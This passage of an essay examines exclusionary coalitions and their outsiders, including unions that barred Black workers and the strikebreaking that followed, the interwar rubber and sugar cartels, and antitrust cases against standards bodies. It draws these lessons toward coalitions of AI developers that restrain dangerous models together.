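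Employers may have hired replacements mainly when strikers already looked weak, which would exaggerate the effect of replacements on whether strikes succeeded. But Rosenbloom (1998), in *Strikebreaking and the Labor Market in the United States*, also found a large effect in a sample of more than 2,000 strikes up to 1894, after allowing for other features of each strike. Local government mattered too. Replacements lowered the chance of success by about 35 percentage points in New York, where the police escorted strikebreakers across picket lines, and by about 21 points in Chicago, whose mayor was reluctant to use the police against strikers.

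Unions shut some workers out, even though outsiders could do so much damage, partly because each member of a small union can earn more. Suppose employers in a town will hire 100 bricklayers at $4 a day or 150 at $3. A union of 100 can hold the wage at $4 if nobody else lays bricks. If it admits 50 more, either the wage falls or a third of the members have no work. In the six-developer example, members refused an applicant for a similar reason, to protect their privileged access to customers.

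Excluding trained bricklayers weakens the union when it strikes. If the 50 barred bricklayers earn $2 a day as porters, they would gladly lay bricks for $3, and the employer would save a dollar a day on each of them. The union's high wage gives the employer a reason to replace its members, and its exclusion of trained workers has left people available to do the work.

A second reason was political. *African-American Strikebreaking from the Civil War to the New Deal* (Whatley, 1993) cites Gerald Friedman's comparison of French and American unions. The French state often sided with labour when it intervened in a dispute, so successful French unions recruited widely, hoping to cause enough disruption to bring the state in. The American authorities usually sided with employers, so successful American unions kept to small groups of skilled workers in key positions, who could strike for a long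 time without much disorder.

Neither reason explains why unions excluded workers by race. A union that only wanted to stay small could have turned away white applicants with the same skills. Prejudice is the obvious explanation, and it could keep a barrier in place even when that barrier caused white members to lose strikes.

### How unions barred Black workers and employers recruited them

After the Civil War, some white labour leaders saw the danger of excluding Black workers. In *The Wages of Whiteness*, Roediger quotes them asking whether to befriend Black workers or allow capital "to turn them as an engine against us". Many of the unions that later made up the American Federation of Labor (AFL), the main federation of craft unions, kept Black workers out anyway. According to the Teamsters union (2021), discrimination elsewhere in the labour market had already confined most Black workers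 to hard and menial work.

Many railway brotherhoods barred Black workers in their constitutions. Other unions had no such rule, but prejudiced local branches made it difficult for Black applicants to join. After 1900 the AFL also chartered separate Black branches, which gave their members union membership but kept them apart from white members.

Whatley searched the historical literature available in 1988 for strikes in which employers used Black strikebreakers. He counted 141 between 1847 and 1929, including 111 from 1880 onwards. Only 12 of the 141 were south of Virginia. Before 1910, 93 per cent were in iron, steel, coal mining, meat packing, the railways and the docks. All these industries except meat packing had southern branches that trained many Black workers, so northern employers could recruit people who already knew the job. After 1910 the share fell to 61 per cent as the practice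 spread to construction, clothing, laundries and other trades.

Between 1890 and 1929, employers used Black strikebreakers more often when a larger share of the workforce was on strike, and less often when more immigrants were arriving from Europe. These two factors account for about 45 per cent of the year-to-year variation. Employers apparently treated Black southerners and new immigrants as alternative sources of labour, though Whatley cautions that his sample is small.

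Some workers made clear that they broke strikes because unions had barred them. In 1894 the American Railway Union, whose constitution excluded Black workers, struck against the Pullman company. Black workers helped break the strike and formed their own group, the Anti-Railway Union.

Samuel Gompers, the president of the AFL, responded to such episodes in 1905 by threatening that Black workers would face a race hatred worse than any yet known if they continued to tear down what white workers had built. In 1913, the Black educator Booker T. Washington instead told the unions that their own prejudice might create "a race of strike breakers".

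### The steel strike of 1919

The most famous case began on 22 September 1919, when workers walked out of steel mills in fifty cities. Some opposed the twelve-hour day and the companies' refusal to bargain. A committee of 24 unions was behind the campaign, with William Z. Foster as its secretary-treasurer (Brecher, *US national steel strike 1919*). The committee gave up in January 1920 without an agreement.

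Most accounts of the strikebreakers trace back to Foster's *The Great Steel Strike and Its Lessons*. He estimated from reports by his own committee's secretaries that there were 30,000 to 40,000 Black strikebreakers, mostly from the South. The Interchurch World Movement, a Protestant body that investigated the strike, also named strikebreakers as a main cause of the defeat and called them "principally Negroes". Later historians, including Sterling Spero and Abram Harris in 1931, thought people at the time exaggerated the role of Black strikebreakers in general. They suggested that a dozen Black men among the strikebreakers looked to strikers like a hundred.

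Foster's number therefore comes from the losing side, which had a motive to blame outsiders. Even if it is right, there was only about one Black strikebreaker for every nine to 12 of the 365,600 strikers he counted. By the end, a little over 100,000 were still on strike, so more than 250,000 had already gone back or moved on. Foster admitted that the skilled workers, who were mostly American-born and white, were the last to strike and the first to return. The defectors were the strikers who went back to the mills, and no membership rule had kept them out.

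The authorities also did much to defeat the strike. A sheriff near Pittsburgh proclaimed that any meeting of three steelworkers would be treated as a riotous assembly. According to Foster, mounted state police in North Clairton rode without warning into a crowd of about 3,000 at a meeting the town had permitted.

Black workers already employed in the mills joined unions and struck at very different rates from place to place. At the Homestead works and its neighbouring plants, eight of 1,737 Black workers joined a union before the strike, and only one of those eight struck. At least 75 per cent of the white unskilled workers there joined, and 90 per cent struck. But in Cleveland and Wheeling, Foster reported, all the Black steelworkers joined and struck "very creditably". National policies of exclusion alone can't explain that contrast, since workers in every city could hear about them.

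Foster nonetheless thought the policies did harm. Company agents cited the unions that barred Black workers to persuade Black workers not to join even the unions that would accept them, and to recruit strikebreakers from outside the industry. Exclusion by some unions could therefore harm the unions that accepted Black workers.

### Split labour markets

The sociologist Edna Bonacich offered a general explanation in *A Theory of Ethnic Antagonism* (1972). She calls a labour market split when two groups of workers command very different wages for the same job. In her account, the wages differ because the groups have different resources and motives, which often go along with ethnicity, but race does not set the wages directly. For instance, a family that has just left a poor farming district may accept a wage that an established worker would refuse.

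In a split market, employers want to replace expensive workers with cheaper ones, the better-paid workers want to prevent this, and the cheaper workers want the jobs. Better-paid workers can protect themselves from being undercut in two ways. They can keep cheaper workers out of the market, as the AFL tried to do by supporting limits on immigration, or they can establish a caste system, in which cheaper workers may work but not in the better jobs.

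By this reasoning, a barrier works only if employers cannot bypass it. American unions could ask Congress to restrict immigration from Europe, but nobody could legally stop Black southerners from moving north. Real southern farm wages were 40 to 50 per cent below northern ones. Once employers had paid Black southerners' train fares, the caste system inside a northern mill broke down at the next strike.

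Historians have found little evidence that Black and white workers in the North were openly paid different wages, which is a difficulty for the theory. Whatley answers that the difference was often hidden in the jobs workers could get and their chances of promotion. He adds that the theory does not need a wage gap, because a union that barred Black workers from good jobs gave them a reason to break its strikes even if it had not raised anybody's pay. Exclusion therefore matters more in his version than in Bonacich's, where the wage difference comes first and exclusion is the response.

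### How much exclusion explains

The simplest objection is that most strikebreakers were not Black. Whatley's list contains nine cases from 1881 to 1886, while in the strikes that Isaac and colleagues studied from the same years, employers brought in replacements about 1,800 times. Whatley's count is certainly too low, since it relies on what historians happened to record, but no plausible correction would close the gap. Even in his cases, Black workers could be a small minority. Of the 1,500 strikebreakers that mine owners brought to Ohio's Hocking Valley in 1884, only 50 were Black. White men whom no union had barred for their race were also willing to take strikers' jobs, so employers could have found strikebreakers among the poor and unemployed without any colour line.

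Employers had other reasons to choose Black strikebreakers. In the 1870s, the Hocking Valley mine owners set up a fund to bring in 400 to 500 Black workers. Angry residents drove the workers out, and the governor sent the militia to bring them back. Whatley suspects that racial violence helped employers, because troops who came to restore order also protected the mines and kept them open. If so, employers gained from white workers' hostility as well as from Black workers' low wages, and changing one union's rules would not have ended that hostility.

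Some recruits did not know they were being taken to a workplace on strike. Eugene Steward, a 19-year-old from South Carolina, boarded a train in Baltimore in November 1919 with about 200 others, Black and white, after recruiters promised him $4 a day. A guard locked the doors, and the train took them to a steelworks in Monessen, Pennsylvania, where workers were on strike. When Steward learned of the strike, he climbed the fence and was caught, then escaped with a rope. He said he did so because "I will not work to break the strike".

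Whatley argues that such deception was exceptional. Most Black strikebreakers had industrial experience, and some moved from one strike to another. In 1919 the Chicago steel companies recruited 8,000 people on State Street, in the heart of the Black community, and turned 500 away. People there could easily find out what was happening.

Many Black strikebreakers made a considered choice, which their communities debated in public. The *Chicago Defender*, the city's leading Black newspaper, advised readers to join unions that would treat them as equals, but considered strikebreaking a legitimate way into industries that had shut them out. In 1922, Black organisations in Milwaukee, where the Black community was small and feared reprisals, jointly opposed a rumoured plan to bring in Black workers during a railway strike. The Urban League, which helped Black migrants find work, was divided. Spero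 and Harris accused its officials of marching recruits past pickets in some cities, while its Pittsburgh branch refused to encourage strikebreaking in 1919 and urged the steelworkers' union to appoint Black organisers. Arnesen's *Specter of the Black Strikebreaker* (2003) treats Black strikebreaking as part of the history of Black workers' activism.

A Black worker shut out of a union could get a better job by breaking its strike, and challenge its colour line at the same time. Strikebreaking also carried less shame in Black neighbourhoods than in white ones, because few residents felt loyal to a union that would not admit them. Exclusion therefore mattered even where poverty and employers' money were the stronger motives, because it weakened one of the main reasons to refuse the work.

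### When unions opened their doors

Unions that admitted Black workers are a direct test of whether membership changed conduct. The Sons of Vulcan, an ironworkers' union, excluded them until 1875, when Pittsburgh employers used Black ironworkers from Richmond, Virginia, to break its strike. By 1881 its successor had voted to admit Black members and was trying to organise the Richmond workers so that employers could not use them again. But when the same union struck at Homestead in 1892, the company employed Black strikebreakers, though historians disagree about how many.

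When the railway owner Jay Gould brought in Black strikebreakers in 1886, the Knights of Labor recruited them. About 90,000 to 95,000 of the Knights' 700,000 members that year were Black.

In New Orleans in 1892, a mostly Black union of teamsters and two mostly white unions, the scalesmen and the packers, struck together for a ten-hour day, overtime pay and preference for union members in hiring. Employers offered to settle with only the two mostly white unions. Those unions refused, and in November some 20,000 or more workers joined a general strike that lasted about four days. The strikers won the shorter day and overtime pay but not the hiring preference. Black and white workers did not need fully integrated unions to resist an offer designed to divide them. But within three years, white dockworkers were attacking Black ones over scarce work, and they killed several. The dock unions rebuilt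 their alliance after 1900, but Whatley lists Black strikebreakers in the city's dock strikes of 1903 and 1907.

Unions that admit workers late may fail to win them over, as happened in Chicago's packing houses. When unions there tried to organise the industry in 1917 and 1918, about 14,000 of its 65,000 workers were Black. According to Foster, the unions admitted them, hired Black organisers, set up a Black branch when critics said that Black members would have no power in a mixed one, and then allowed free transfers between branches when critics called that segregation. They won the eight-hour day and higher pay for everyone, but never organised most of the Black workers. Many Black ministers, editors and politicians said that strikebreaking had got their people into the industry and would help them advance. Foster presents this as bad advice, but many Black workers had in fact been hired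 as strikebreakers.

Behaviour changed in the 1930s, when a new federation, the Congress of Industrial Organizations (CIO), set out to recruit everyone in an industry regardless of skill or race. At the meatpacking company Wilson, Black workers in the slaughtering departments led stoppages for a CIO union. *Racial Competition and Class Solidarity* compares nine organising drives and strikes. It finds that CIO unions united Black and white workers several times, but that over the longer period it covers, such efforts more often failed because of racial competition.

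Ford was harder for the CIO to organise because the company had hired many more Black workers than other car makers, and many of them trusted it more than any union. When the United Automobile Workers struck at Ford's River Rouge plant in April 1941, more than a thousand Black workers stayed inside. Walter White, the head of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), came to Detroit and urged them to leave, while the union's Black organisers tried to win over others. Ford gave way after about ten days, and that summer it signed a contract covering both Black and white workers.

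Black workers did not gain equal treatment by joining unions. In 1943 about 25,000 white workers at the Packard plant in Detroit stopped work because the company had promoted three Black colleagues, and the union's national leaders had to order them back. *Segmented Work, Race-Conscious Workers* (Sugrue) describes whole sections of Ex-Cell-O, a Detroit machinery maker, that had no Black employees after the Second World War, even though leaders of the union branch there had opposed discrimination. *Beyond the 'Proletarian turn'* (Ayers, 2013) found that stronger unions in Detroit and New York often reinforced the limits on Black employment between 1933 and 1941.

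The effect of admitting Black workers to unions is also hard to separate from the effect of the law. The Wagner Act of 1935 protected the right to organise, and Whatley dates the end of strikebreaking's advantages to its passage. Black workers would have had less reason to break strikes after that year even if the CIO had shut them out as the AFL had.

### Craft guilds and rural workshops

European craft guilds allow a comparison with barriers where race was not the main issue. For centuries a guild could decide who practised a trade in its town. Members typically had to serve an apprenticeship and pay fees, and Sheilagh Ogilvie's *The European Guilds* (2019) describes how guilds also shut out most women, Jews and many migrants. Guilds claimed to protect quality, but the restrictions also protected members from competition.

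Much of the work moved to the countryside, where guild rules often did not apply. Merchants took wool or yarn to households there and paid them to spin and weave between farm tasks. The town guilds could not admit these workers on guild terms or easily stop them from undercutting guild members. They asked rulers to ban the rural trade, and in fourteenth-century Flanders townsmen marched out and smashed village looms.

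However, the barriers may not have caused the move to the countryside. Merchants had other good reasons to leave the towns, because country families accepted lower pay since they also farmed, and some processes needed running water. Most rural weavers had never applied to a guild. In the Black Forest, where Ogilvie studied the worsted industry, the weavers' guild covered the villages too, and rural production grew under its rules. A closer parallel to the barred bricklayers is the trained journeyman who could not become a master and worked illegally in a back room or suburb. He would presumably have accepted the guild's standards in return for the right to practise his trade.

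### People who would have joined

Exclusion hurt a union most when it barred workers who had the right skills and wanted to join. The clearest example is the Black tradesmen who broke a Chicago building strike in 1900. They had learned their trades in the South but had been working as servants because the unions would not admit them. The unions let them in only after they broke the strike. If the unions had admitted them earlier, employers would have had to look further for skilled replacements, though some of the new members might still have returned to work early, as many white strikers did in 1919.

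Other barred workers also learned from the Chicago unions that strikebreaking could get them work when applying to join a union had not. In 1924 the NAACP wrote to the AFL that Black workers had "ceased to beg admission to the union ranks" because they were becoming more valuable to employers as non-union workers. People who might have joined in 1900 now had jobs that gave them reasons to stay out, and sometimes foremen and ministers who did the same. This helps explain why the packing-house unions could change their rules within months but could not win the trust of the people they had invited.

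When Congress was considering the Wagner Act, the NAACP and the Urban League defended strikebreaking as a regrettable weapon against unions that discriminated, but they did not ask to keep it permanently. They proposed an amendment that would have denied the law's benefits to any union that barred workers by race, which would have given unions a reason to stop excluding them. Congress passed the act without the amendment.

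## What happened when producers agreed limits and left rivals out?

The Chicago building tradesmen wanted to join a union and could not, but two large commodity agreements that producers made between the world wars seem not to have barred anyone who wanted to join. Dutch rubber growers refused to join the British in 1922. The sugar agreement limited exports, so it had no terms for several importing countries that expanded their output after 1931. Both agreements still show how members behave when large rivals keep growing.

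### Rubber, 1922 to 1928

By the early 1920s, growers were producing too much rubber for a world in recession. Wueschner's *Herbert Hoover, Great Britain, and the Rubber Crisis, 1923-1926* describes how falling prices led British producers to seek government help. The resulting Stevenson scheme limited exports from Ceylon and Malaya. The Hokitika Guardian (1922) reported that growers could at first export 60 per cent of their standard production, an assessment of what they could normally grow. The allowance would rise in stages until the price averaged 15 old pence a pound. Exports above the limit incurred a prohibitive duty.

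The British expected plantations to produce rubber for about 10 pence a pound. At a price of 15 pence, an estate with that cost made 5 pence on each pound it sold. If it could export only 60 per cent of its standard production, it earned 3 pence for each pound it could grow. An unrestricted estate with the same costs earned 5 pence.

According to *A survey of the trade in rubber manufactured goods*, the Dutch "refused to come into the scheme". British estates in the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia, grew 25 to 30 per cent of the colony's rubber and promised to follow the limits voluntarily if Malaya and Ceylon made them compulsory. That left at least 70 per cent of the colony's output unrestricted.

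By July 1925 Dutch producers were gaining on the British. The colonial secretary, Leo Amery, told Parliament that he had no accurate statistics for the Dutch colony, but understood that its planted area and output had both grown, especially among native growers. He added that British net exports were lower in 1924 than in 1922, though higher than in any year before that (Hansard, 1925).

The scheme still raised the price, although a change in car tyres also contributed. *A survey of the trade in rubber manufactured goods* reported that new low-pressure tyres each needed about two pounds more rubber, and that the price rose from 18 pence in January 1925 to 56 pence in June. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) cites an estimate that the rubber cartel of 1923 to 1928 charged 400 per cent above marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. That was the highest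 markup in a sample of 54 cartels, which averaged 45 per cent.

Such a price gave outsiders a strong reason to plant, but a rubber tree takes five to six years to produce a commercial crop, and its output keeps rising until it is 12 to 14 years old. Trees planted when the scheme began were ready around 1928, and those planted at the 1925 peak were ready in 1930 or 1931. Until then, growers could increase output only by waiting for older trees to mature or by tapping their existing trees harder. *A survey of the trade in rubber manufactured goods* reports that some native growers tapped so drastically that they had to replant. The delay protected the scheme in its early years, but it also meant that much of the new planting produced rubber only after the members had dropped their limits.

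The British at first kept their restriction scheme despite Dutch growth. A question in Hansard (1926) noted that the Colonial Office had announced in April 1926 that it would bring back restrictions if the price averaged less than 21 pence, well above the original target of 15. A year later, in Hansard's *rubber output restriction*, a member of Parliament asked whether the policy was helping the Dutch to expand at British expense. Amery replied that stable prices "must obviously benefit all producers who are not subject to restriction", which is a fair description of free-riding. He saw no reason to expect long-term harm to British interests. The government ended the scheme in November 1928.

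Planters in Malaya and Ceylon could not lawfully leave the scheme, so it did not depend on their continued consent. The government that had imposed the limits openly abandoned them. Besides Dutch expansion, the scheme faced pressure from Herbert Hoover, then the American commerce secretary, who campaigned for repeal and encouraged American producers to develop their own sources of rubber. Customers who dislike a coalition's terms enough can therefore create new rivals outside it.

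### Sugar, 1930 to 1933

In the 1920s, before it had an agreement with other sugar exporters, Cuba cut its crop and asked them to do the same. According to a history by the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), the Dutch offered only vague cooperation, and Czechoslovakia, Poland and Germany contributed very little. Java, then a Dutch colony, was still selling well in Asia and had developed cane varieties with higher yields. It began to negotiate seriously only after its exports had fallen and India had moved to protect its growers with import duties.

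Thomas Chadbourne, a New York lawyer whose clients included banks with interests in Cuban sugar, led the negotiations. In August 1930 he reached an unwritten agreement with the American industry. Cuba would send no more than 2.8 million tons to the United States in 1931, while American producing areas and the Philippines would hold their output at the 1930 level. In May 1931 the sugar industries of nine countries, including Cuba, Java, Germany and Poland, signed a formal agreement that set export quotas for five years.

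The signatories produced nearly half of the world's sugar in 1931 but only a quarter by 1933/34. They had cut their output by 7.168 million tons, while the rest of the world had added 5.204 million. These figures imply that the signatories' output fell by about half, from 13 or 14 million tons to 6 or 7 million. Even if outsiders had not expanded, the signatories' share would have dropped to just under a third. When a coalition loses market share, most of the loss may therefore come from its own cuts.

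The outsiders' extra sugar equalled 73 per cent of the members' cut, but much of it was not leakage, because it had causes other than the members' restraint. In 1930 the United States had raised its duty on Cuban raw sugar to 2 cents a pound, which encouraged its own producers. Growing sugar production in Formosa, now Taiwan, made Japan largely self-sufficient. As importers grew more of their own sugar, exporters lost customers and had to produce less. Java and Germany never filled their quotas, so the agreement cannot have caused the whole cut.

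Cuba lost especially heavily in the American market. USDA's figures show each area's share of the sugar Americans consumed, followed by the share the US government assigned it in 1934.

| Producing area | 1930 | 1933 | 1934 quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba | 44% | 25% | 29% |
| Philippines | 12% | 20% | 16% |
| Puerto Rico | 12% | 13% | 12% |
| Hawaii | 12% | 16% | 14% |
| US mainland | 20% | 27% | 28% |

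Sugar output in areas with duty-free access to the American market grew by 1.587 million tons during the restrictions, although the unwritten agreement had called for stable output there. More than half of this growth was in the Philippines. It is hard to say whether these growers defected, because some may never have agreed to anything. Hawaiian producers, for example, had no representative at Chadbourne's meeting.

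The signatories also argued among themselves. In March 1932 Javanese growers objected to any restriction that year, but they and the Cubans then accepted a compromise that tied export cuts to the amount by which Java's production exceeded 1.5 million tons, according to the Auckland Star's *Sugar Production* (1932). Such adjustments kept the agreement working through 1932, but it was losing its effect by 1933. Export markets had shrunk so much that no member was tempted to exceed its quota. USDA attributes the failure partly to the fact that importing countries had not joined and could still increase their own production, and partly to the Depression, which might have caused any plan to fail.

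Sugar production in Cuba, which had pushed hardest for restraint, fell by 61 per cent between 1929 and 1933, and many Cuban producers went bankrupt. According to the encyclopedia entry *Chadbourne Plan*, the plan imposed its largest cut on Cuba, which harmed sharecroppers and cane cutters but benefited American banks that held stockpiled sugar.

### Bringing the outsiders in

After the Stevenson scheme ended, rubber producers tried several times to agree on new limits. Time reported that the price fell to 8 cents a pound when the Dutch East Indies again refused to restrict output. The price had been above a dollar in 1925.

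The Dutch finally joined in 1934, when the governments of Britain, India, France, the Netherlands and Siam signed an agreement on 7 May (Hansard, 1934). *Rubber Trade Control* (Hawera Star, 1934) describes the growers' proposal, which set export quotas until the end of 1938, prohibited further planting and limited replanting to one-fifth. The ban addressed the new planting that high prices had encouraged under the Stevenson scheme. The committee running the agreement represented 98 per cent of the world's producers, Time reported, and in the spring of 1937 the price passed 25 cents for the first time since 1929. It then fell to 14 cents as demand slumped, so even nearly complete membership did not keep the price stable.

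The Dutch could have joined in 1922 as well. They seem to have changed their minds because staying outside was no longer profitable, as with Java's sugar growers a few years earlier. This is a problem for a coalition that hopes its success will attract outsiders. The Stevenson scheme's high prices made staying out more attractive, and the Dutch joined its successor only after prices had collapsed.

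Unlike the Stevenson scheme, the 1934 agreement also left anyone who had not yet planted rubber with little chance of entering the business. *The Most Modern Way* reports that planters in Malaya had worried about native growers taking over a largely European industry. The economists P.T. Bauer and K.E. Knorr later attacked the agreement as an imperial plot to protect investors. Historians have noted that it froze the division of the industry between European investors and Malay smallholders. An AI agreement that limited every developer to its present computing power would similarly protect established companies from newcomers.

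Sugar producers widened their agreement too. The American Sugar Act of 1934 replaced the unwritten agreement with the compulsory quotas in the table. Almost all Cuban producers considered these a great improvement on the 1930 tariff, and the basic system lasted until 1974. Cuba had also campaigned through the League of Nations since 1927 for an international treaty. Fakhri's *The 1937 International Sugar Agreement* describes this as partly an attempt to gain some independence from American financiers. UK Parliament's *International Agreement regarding the Regulation of Production and Marketing of Sugar* (1937) lists 24 parties, including India and two large importers, Britain and the United States.

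### How cartels usually end

Demand for both rubber and sugar swung unusually sharply. Levenstein and Suslow reviewed studies of many other cartels, including large samples of legal cartels and of cartels that prosecutors had caught. The average duration in these samples ranged from 3.7 to 10 years. They also examined 50 periods of cooperation in 19 industries that researchers had studied in depth. Half of those periods lasted six years or less, but a few lasted decades and raised the average to 14 years. The Stevenson scheme, which lasted six years, was therefore fairly typical.

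The large studies that recorded why cartels ended were by Paul Eckbo, who used two samples, James Griffin, and Suslow herself.

| Study | Cartels | Cheating or disagreement | New rivals or substitutes | Wars and other external shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eckbo, sample 1 | 23 | 44% | 26% | 30% |
| Eckbo, sample 2 | 29 | 59% | 41% | – |
| Griffin | 54 | 33% | 33% | 50% |
| Suslow | 71 | 24% | 16% | 42% |

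Griffin's percentages add up to more than 100 because he listed several causes for some cartels. In Suslow's sample, antitrust charges ended the remaining 18 per cent.

New rivals were a common cause of failure, but they did not end most cartels in any of these samples. In the 19 industries, they were the main cause in just over a third of the periods studied. Bargaining problems ended about a quarter of the periods, and cheating ended only three. The large studies may therefore overstate the importance of secret cheating when they combine it with disagreement. Members more often failed to agree on new terms when conditions changed, as nearly happened with Java and Cuba in 1932.

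Some of those bargaining problems also involved outsiders. If a cartel invited a new rival to join but could not agree on the rival's share, Levenstein and Suslow counted the failure as a bargaining problem. Inviting everyone therefore does not remove the risk of collapse, because a cartel can collapse while trying to admit an outsider.

Outsiders generally become a greater threat to a cartel over time, because they have longer to respond to high prices. In one study, a cartel in its tenth year was 28 to 48 per cent more likely to dissolve than one in its fifth. Three studies found that cartels lasted longer when they controlled more of the market, which is a reason to worry about leaving out large producers, though leaving out small ones may matter less. In a thesis on cartel membership, Havell found that small firms in large cartels were the most likely to join and leave, and that cartels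 where firms joined and left more often were less likely to break down in any given period.

These statistics come from an unrepresentative set of cartels. Prosecutors may catch the clumsier ones, while historians prefer those that succeeded and left records. Some cartels also formally existed for years without changing prices much, so a cartel's duration proves little about its effect. Levenstein and Suslow exclude state-run cartels because governments have aims besides profit, so their conclusions fit the private sugar agreement better than the compulsory rubber scheme.

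### Why some cartels survived their outsiders

American salt producers repeatedly tried to fix prices in the nineteenth century, but each attempt collapsed within a year or two because, Levenstein and Suslow report, new producers could enter the business too easily. The De Beers diamond cartel, by contrast, lasted about a century before its first breakdown. When new diamond producers appeared, the cartel took them in without disrupting its prices. The largest firm's share of the market fell only from nearly 100 per cent in 1880 to 80 per cent in 1994. The members sold their diamonds through a joint agency, which made secret cheating harder and may have made it difficult for outsiders to sell on their own.

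Shipping cartels also lasted about 50 years at a time. A study of 47 attempts by new companies to compete with merchant shipping cartels found that the members sometimes accepted the newcomer and sometimes started a price war. A typical war lasted three months and halved prices on the newcomer's routes, which could drive out a small company without much money. The decision was not always commercial, as cartels were more likely to accept newcomers whose owners had high social status.

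High entry costs help a coalition because few outsiders can supply what it withholds, and it can negotiate with each of them. Frontier AI developers have some of this protection because their work requires enormous computing power. But outsiders that distil the leaders' models have stayed within months of those leaders, while Dutch rubber planters had to wait at least five years to harvest a new crop.

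### Restraint for profit and restraint for safety

Cartels restrict output to raise prices, which usually hurts their customers. Dutch growers who sold more rubber helped tyre makers and drivers, even if they reduced British profits. A safety coalition holds back a model to prevent harm, so an outsider that releases a similar model may harm people who never used it. Members of cartels and safety coalitions can still face the same incentives, because a rival can take the sales they give up.

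Governments have reason to treat the two differently. In October 1933 the American agriculture secretary rejected a sugar agreement drafted by the industry. He said it favoured processors over farmers, and he refused to exempt companies from antitrust law without definite protection for consumers. AI developers seeking permission to slow down together would presumably face the same demand, and could meet it only by showing that their limits reduce a real danger.

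Cartels also reward outsiders by raising prices, which safety coalitions don't necessarily do. The British raised the price of rubber, so the Dutch made more profit on every pound of rubber they were already selling. But an outsider with a much weaker model may gain little when AI developers delay a dangerous one.

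## What happened when standards bodies and nuclear powers shut others out?

Standards bodies and nuclear powers are a closer match for AI coalitions than rubber and sugar producers are. They have shut others out in the name of safety or security, while the producers limited their output to raise prices. American manufacturers that could not get a safety body's approval went to court. Britain and India, cut off from nuclear knowledge and materials, built what they needed themselves.

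### A gas burner without a seal

Radiant Burners, a small company in Lombard, Illinois, made a ceramic gas burner for heating buildings. The American Gas Association tested such burners and put a seal of approval on those that passed. In its complaint, Radiant Burners (1958) alleged that the association's members included practically all public gas utilities and several of Radiant's competitors.

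In *Radiant Burners, Inc. v. Peoples Gas Light & Coke Co* (1961), the US Supreme Court had to decide whether Radiant had a case. The opinion, printed in *United States Reports Volume 364* (1961), sets out the company's allegations. Radiant said it submitted its burner twice and never got the seal, although the burner was safer and more efficient than approved models and just as durable. It claimed that the tests followed no objective standard and that competitors influenced them. It also alleged that the utilities refused to supply gas for the burner because it lacked the seal, so customers would not buy it.

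Radiant sued the association and ten of its members: two gas utilities, two pipeline companies and six burner makers. The lower courts dismissed the suit. The appeals court reasoned that the public had not suffered, because overall burner sales had not noticeably fallen. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that a conspiracy to refuse gas would be illegal even if it ruined only one firm, so small that its loss made little difference to the wider economy.

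The Court ruled only that the alleged conduct, if proven, would break the law. It did not decide whether the burner was safe or whether anyone had conspired, and Radiant still had to prove its allegations. The docket number dates the case to 1957. It was still in the trial court five years later, as *Radiant Burners, Inc. v. American Gas Association* (1962), with many more defendants, and the company was petitioning the U.S. Supreme Court again in December 1963.

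### A boiler device and an unofficial letter

The facts of *American Soc'y of Mechanical Eng'rs v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982) are much firmer because the case went to a jury. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) is a non-profit that then had over 90,000 members and published more than 400 codes and standards. Its boiler code was formally advisory, but 46 states had adopted it. The code required every heating boiler to have a device that cuts off the fuel when the water runs low, since a dry boiler can explode.

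McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. Hydrolevel entered in the mid-1960s with a version that included a time delay, and early in 1971 it won over an important customer, Brooklyn Union Gas. John James, a McDonnell & Miller vice president, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay met the code. ASME passed the letter to Hardin, who wrote the reply. He avoided showing it to the rest of the subcommittee by treating it as "unofficial".

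The reply, on ASME's stationery, said a delay would leave no positive assurance that the water would stay above a dangerous level. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen told customers that Hydrolevel's product failed the code. An appeals court later found the reply's reasoning flawed, because a device placed high enough on the boiler can wait a little and still cut off the fuel in time.

Hydrolevel learned of the letter months later from a former customer. It asked ASME for a correction, and in June 1972 ASME conceded that the code did not prohibit time delays. But the same reply "confirmed the intent" of the damaging letter, and customers stayed wary. An internal investigation in 1974 found that all ASME's officials had acted properly. James's part became public only in March 1975, when he testified to a Senate subcommittee. Hydrolevel sued within a few months, but by the time the trial began it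 had sold all its assets, except the lawsuit, for salvage value.

The jury found for Hydrolevel, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict 6–3. Five of the six justices held that ASME was liable for what its officials did with its apparent authority, even if they acted only to benefit their employers. Otherwise, they reasoned, a standards body could avoid liability by staying ignorant of what its volunteers did. They also noted that nobody was challenging a good-faith interpretation reasonably based on health or safety. A safety body can therefore still make an honest ruling that ruins a product, although the Court left the limits of its liability open.

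Justice Lewis Powell, dissenting, worried about the effect of triple damages on non-profit bodies. ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 inquiries a year about the boiler code alone, and one fraudulent answer had exposed the whole organisation to liability. Any AI coalition that certifies models using experts on loan from its members faces the same concern. It could answer fewer questions to avoid liability, which would hurt the small developers that most need answers.

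### A packed vote on plastic pipe

Unlike Hardin and James, who worked in secret, steel producers shut out a rival by following the rules. The National Fire Protection Association, whose members include companies, unions, insurers, firefighters and officials, publishes the National Electrical Code, which many state and local governments routinely adopt as law. The code allowed builders to run electrical wires through steel pipe, or conduit. Indian Head, which made plastic conduit, wanted the code to allow that too. One of the association's expert panels agreed, and the proposal then needed only a simple majority at the 1980 annual meeting.

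Allied Tube, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, agreed with other steel interests to pack the meeting with new members whose only job was to vote against the proposal (*Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc*, 1988). They recruited 230 people, according to Quimbee's summary of the case. LexPlug attributes 155 of them to Allied alone. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

Plastic conduit lost the vote and was left out of the 1981 code, and many contractors and inspectors would not accept a product that the code did not cover. Indian Head appealed to the association's board, lost, and then sued Allied. The jury found that Allied had broken none of the association's rules and had acted at least partly because it genuinely believed plastic conduit was unsafe. It still held Allied liable for subverting the process and put Indian Head's lost profits at $3.8 million, which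 the law tripled.

Allied claimed the immunity that American law gives companies when they jointly lobby a government. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the claim by seven votes to two. It reasoned that the association was a private body in which competitors had financial reasons to restrain trade, and that legislatures' adoption of its code did not make it a legislature. Allied had obeyed the association's rules, but the Court found this insufficient because the rules failed to stop interested members from biasing the result.

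The case is directly relevant to standards like those the six signatories of the White House Accord have agreed to write. If a government later adopts their text, the companies cannot count on this immunity to protect how they wrote it. The jury's finding about Allied's motives is just as relevant, because a closed-model company that votes to fail every open-weight model may sincerely believe that open weights are dangerous and also stand to gain from the vote.

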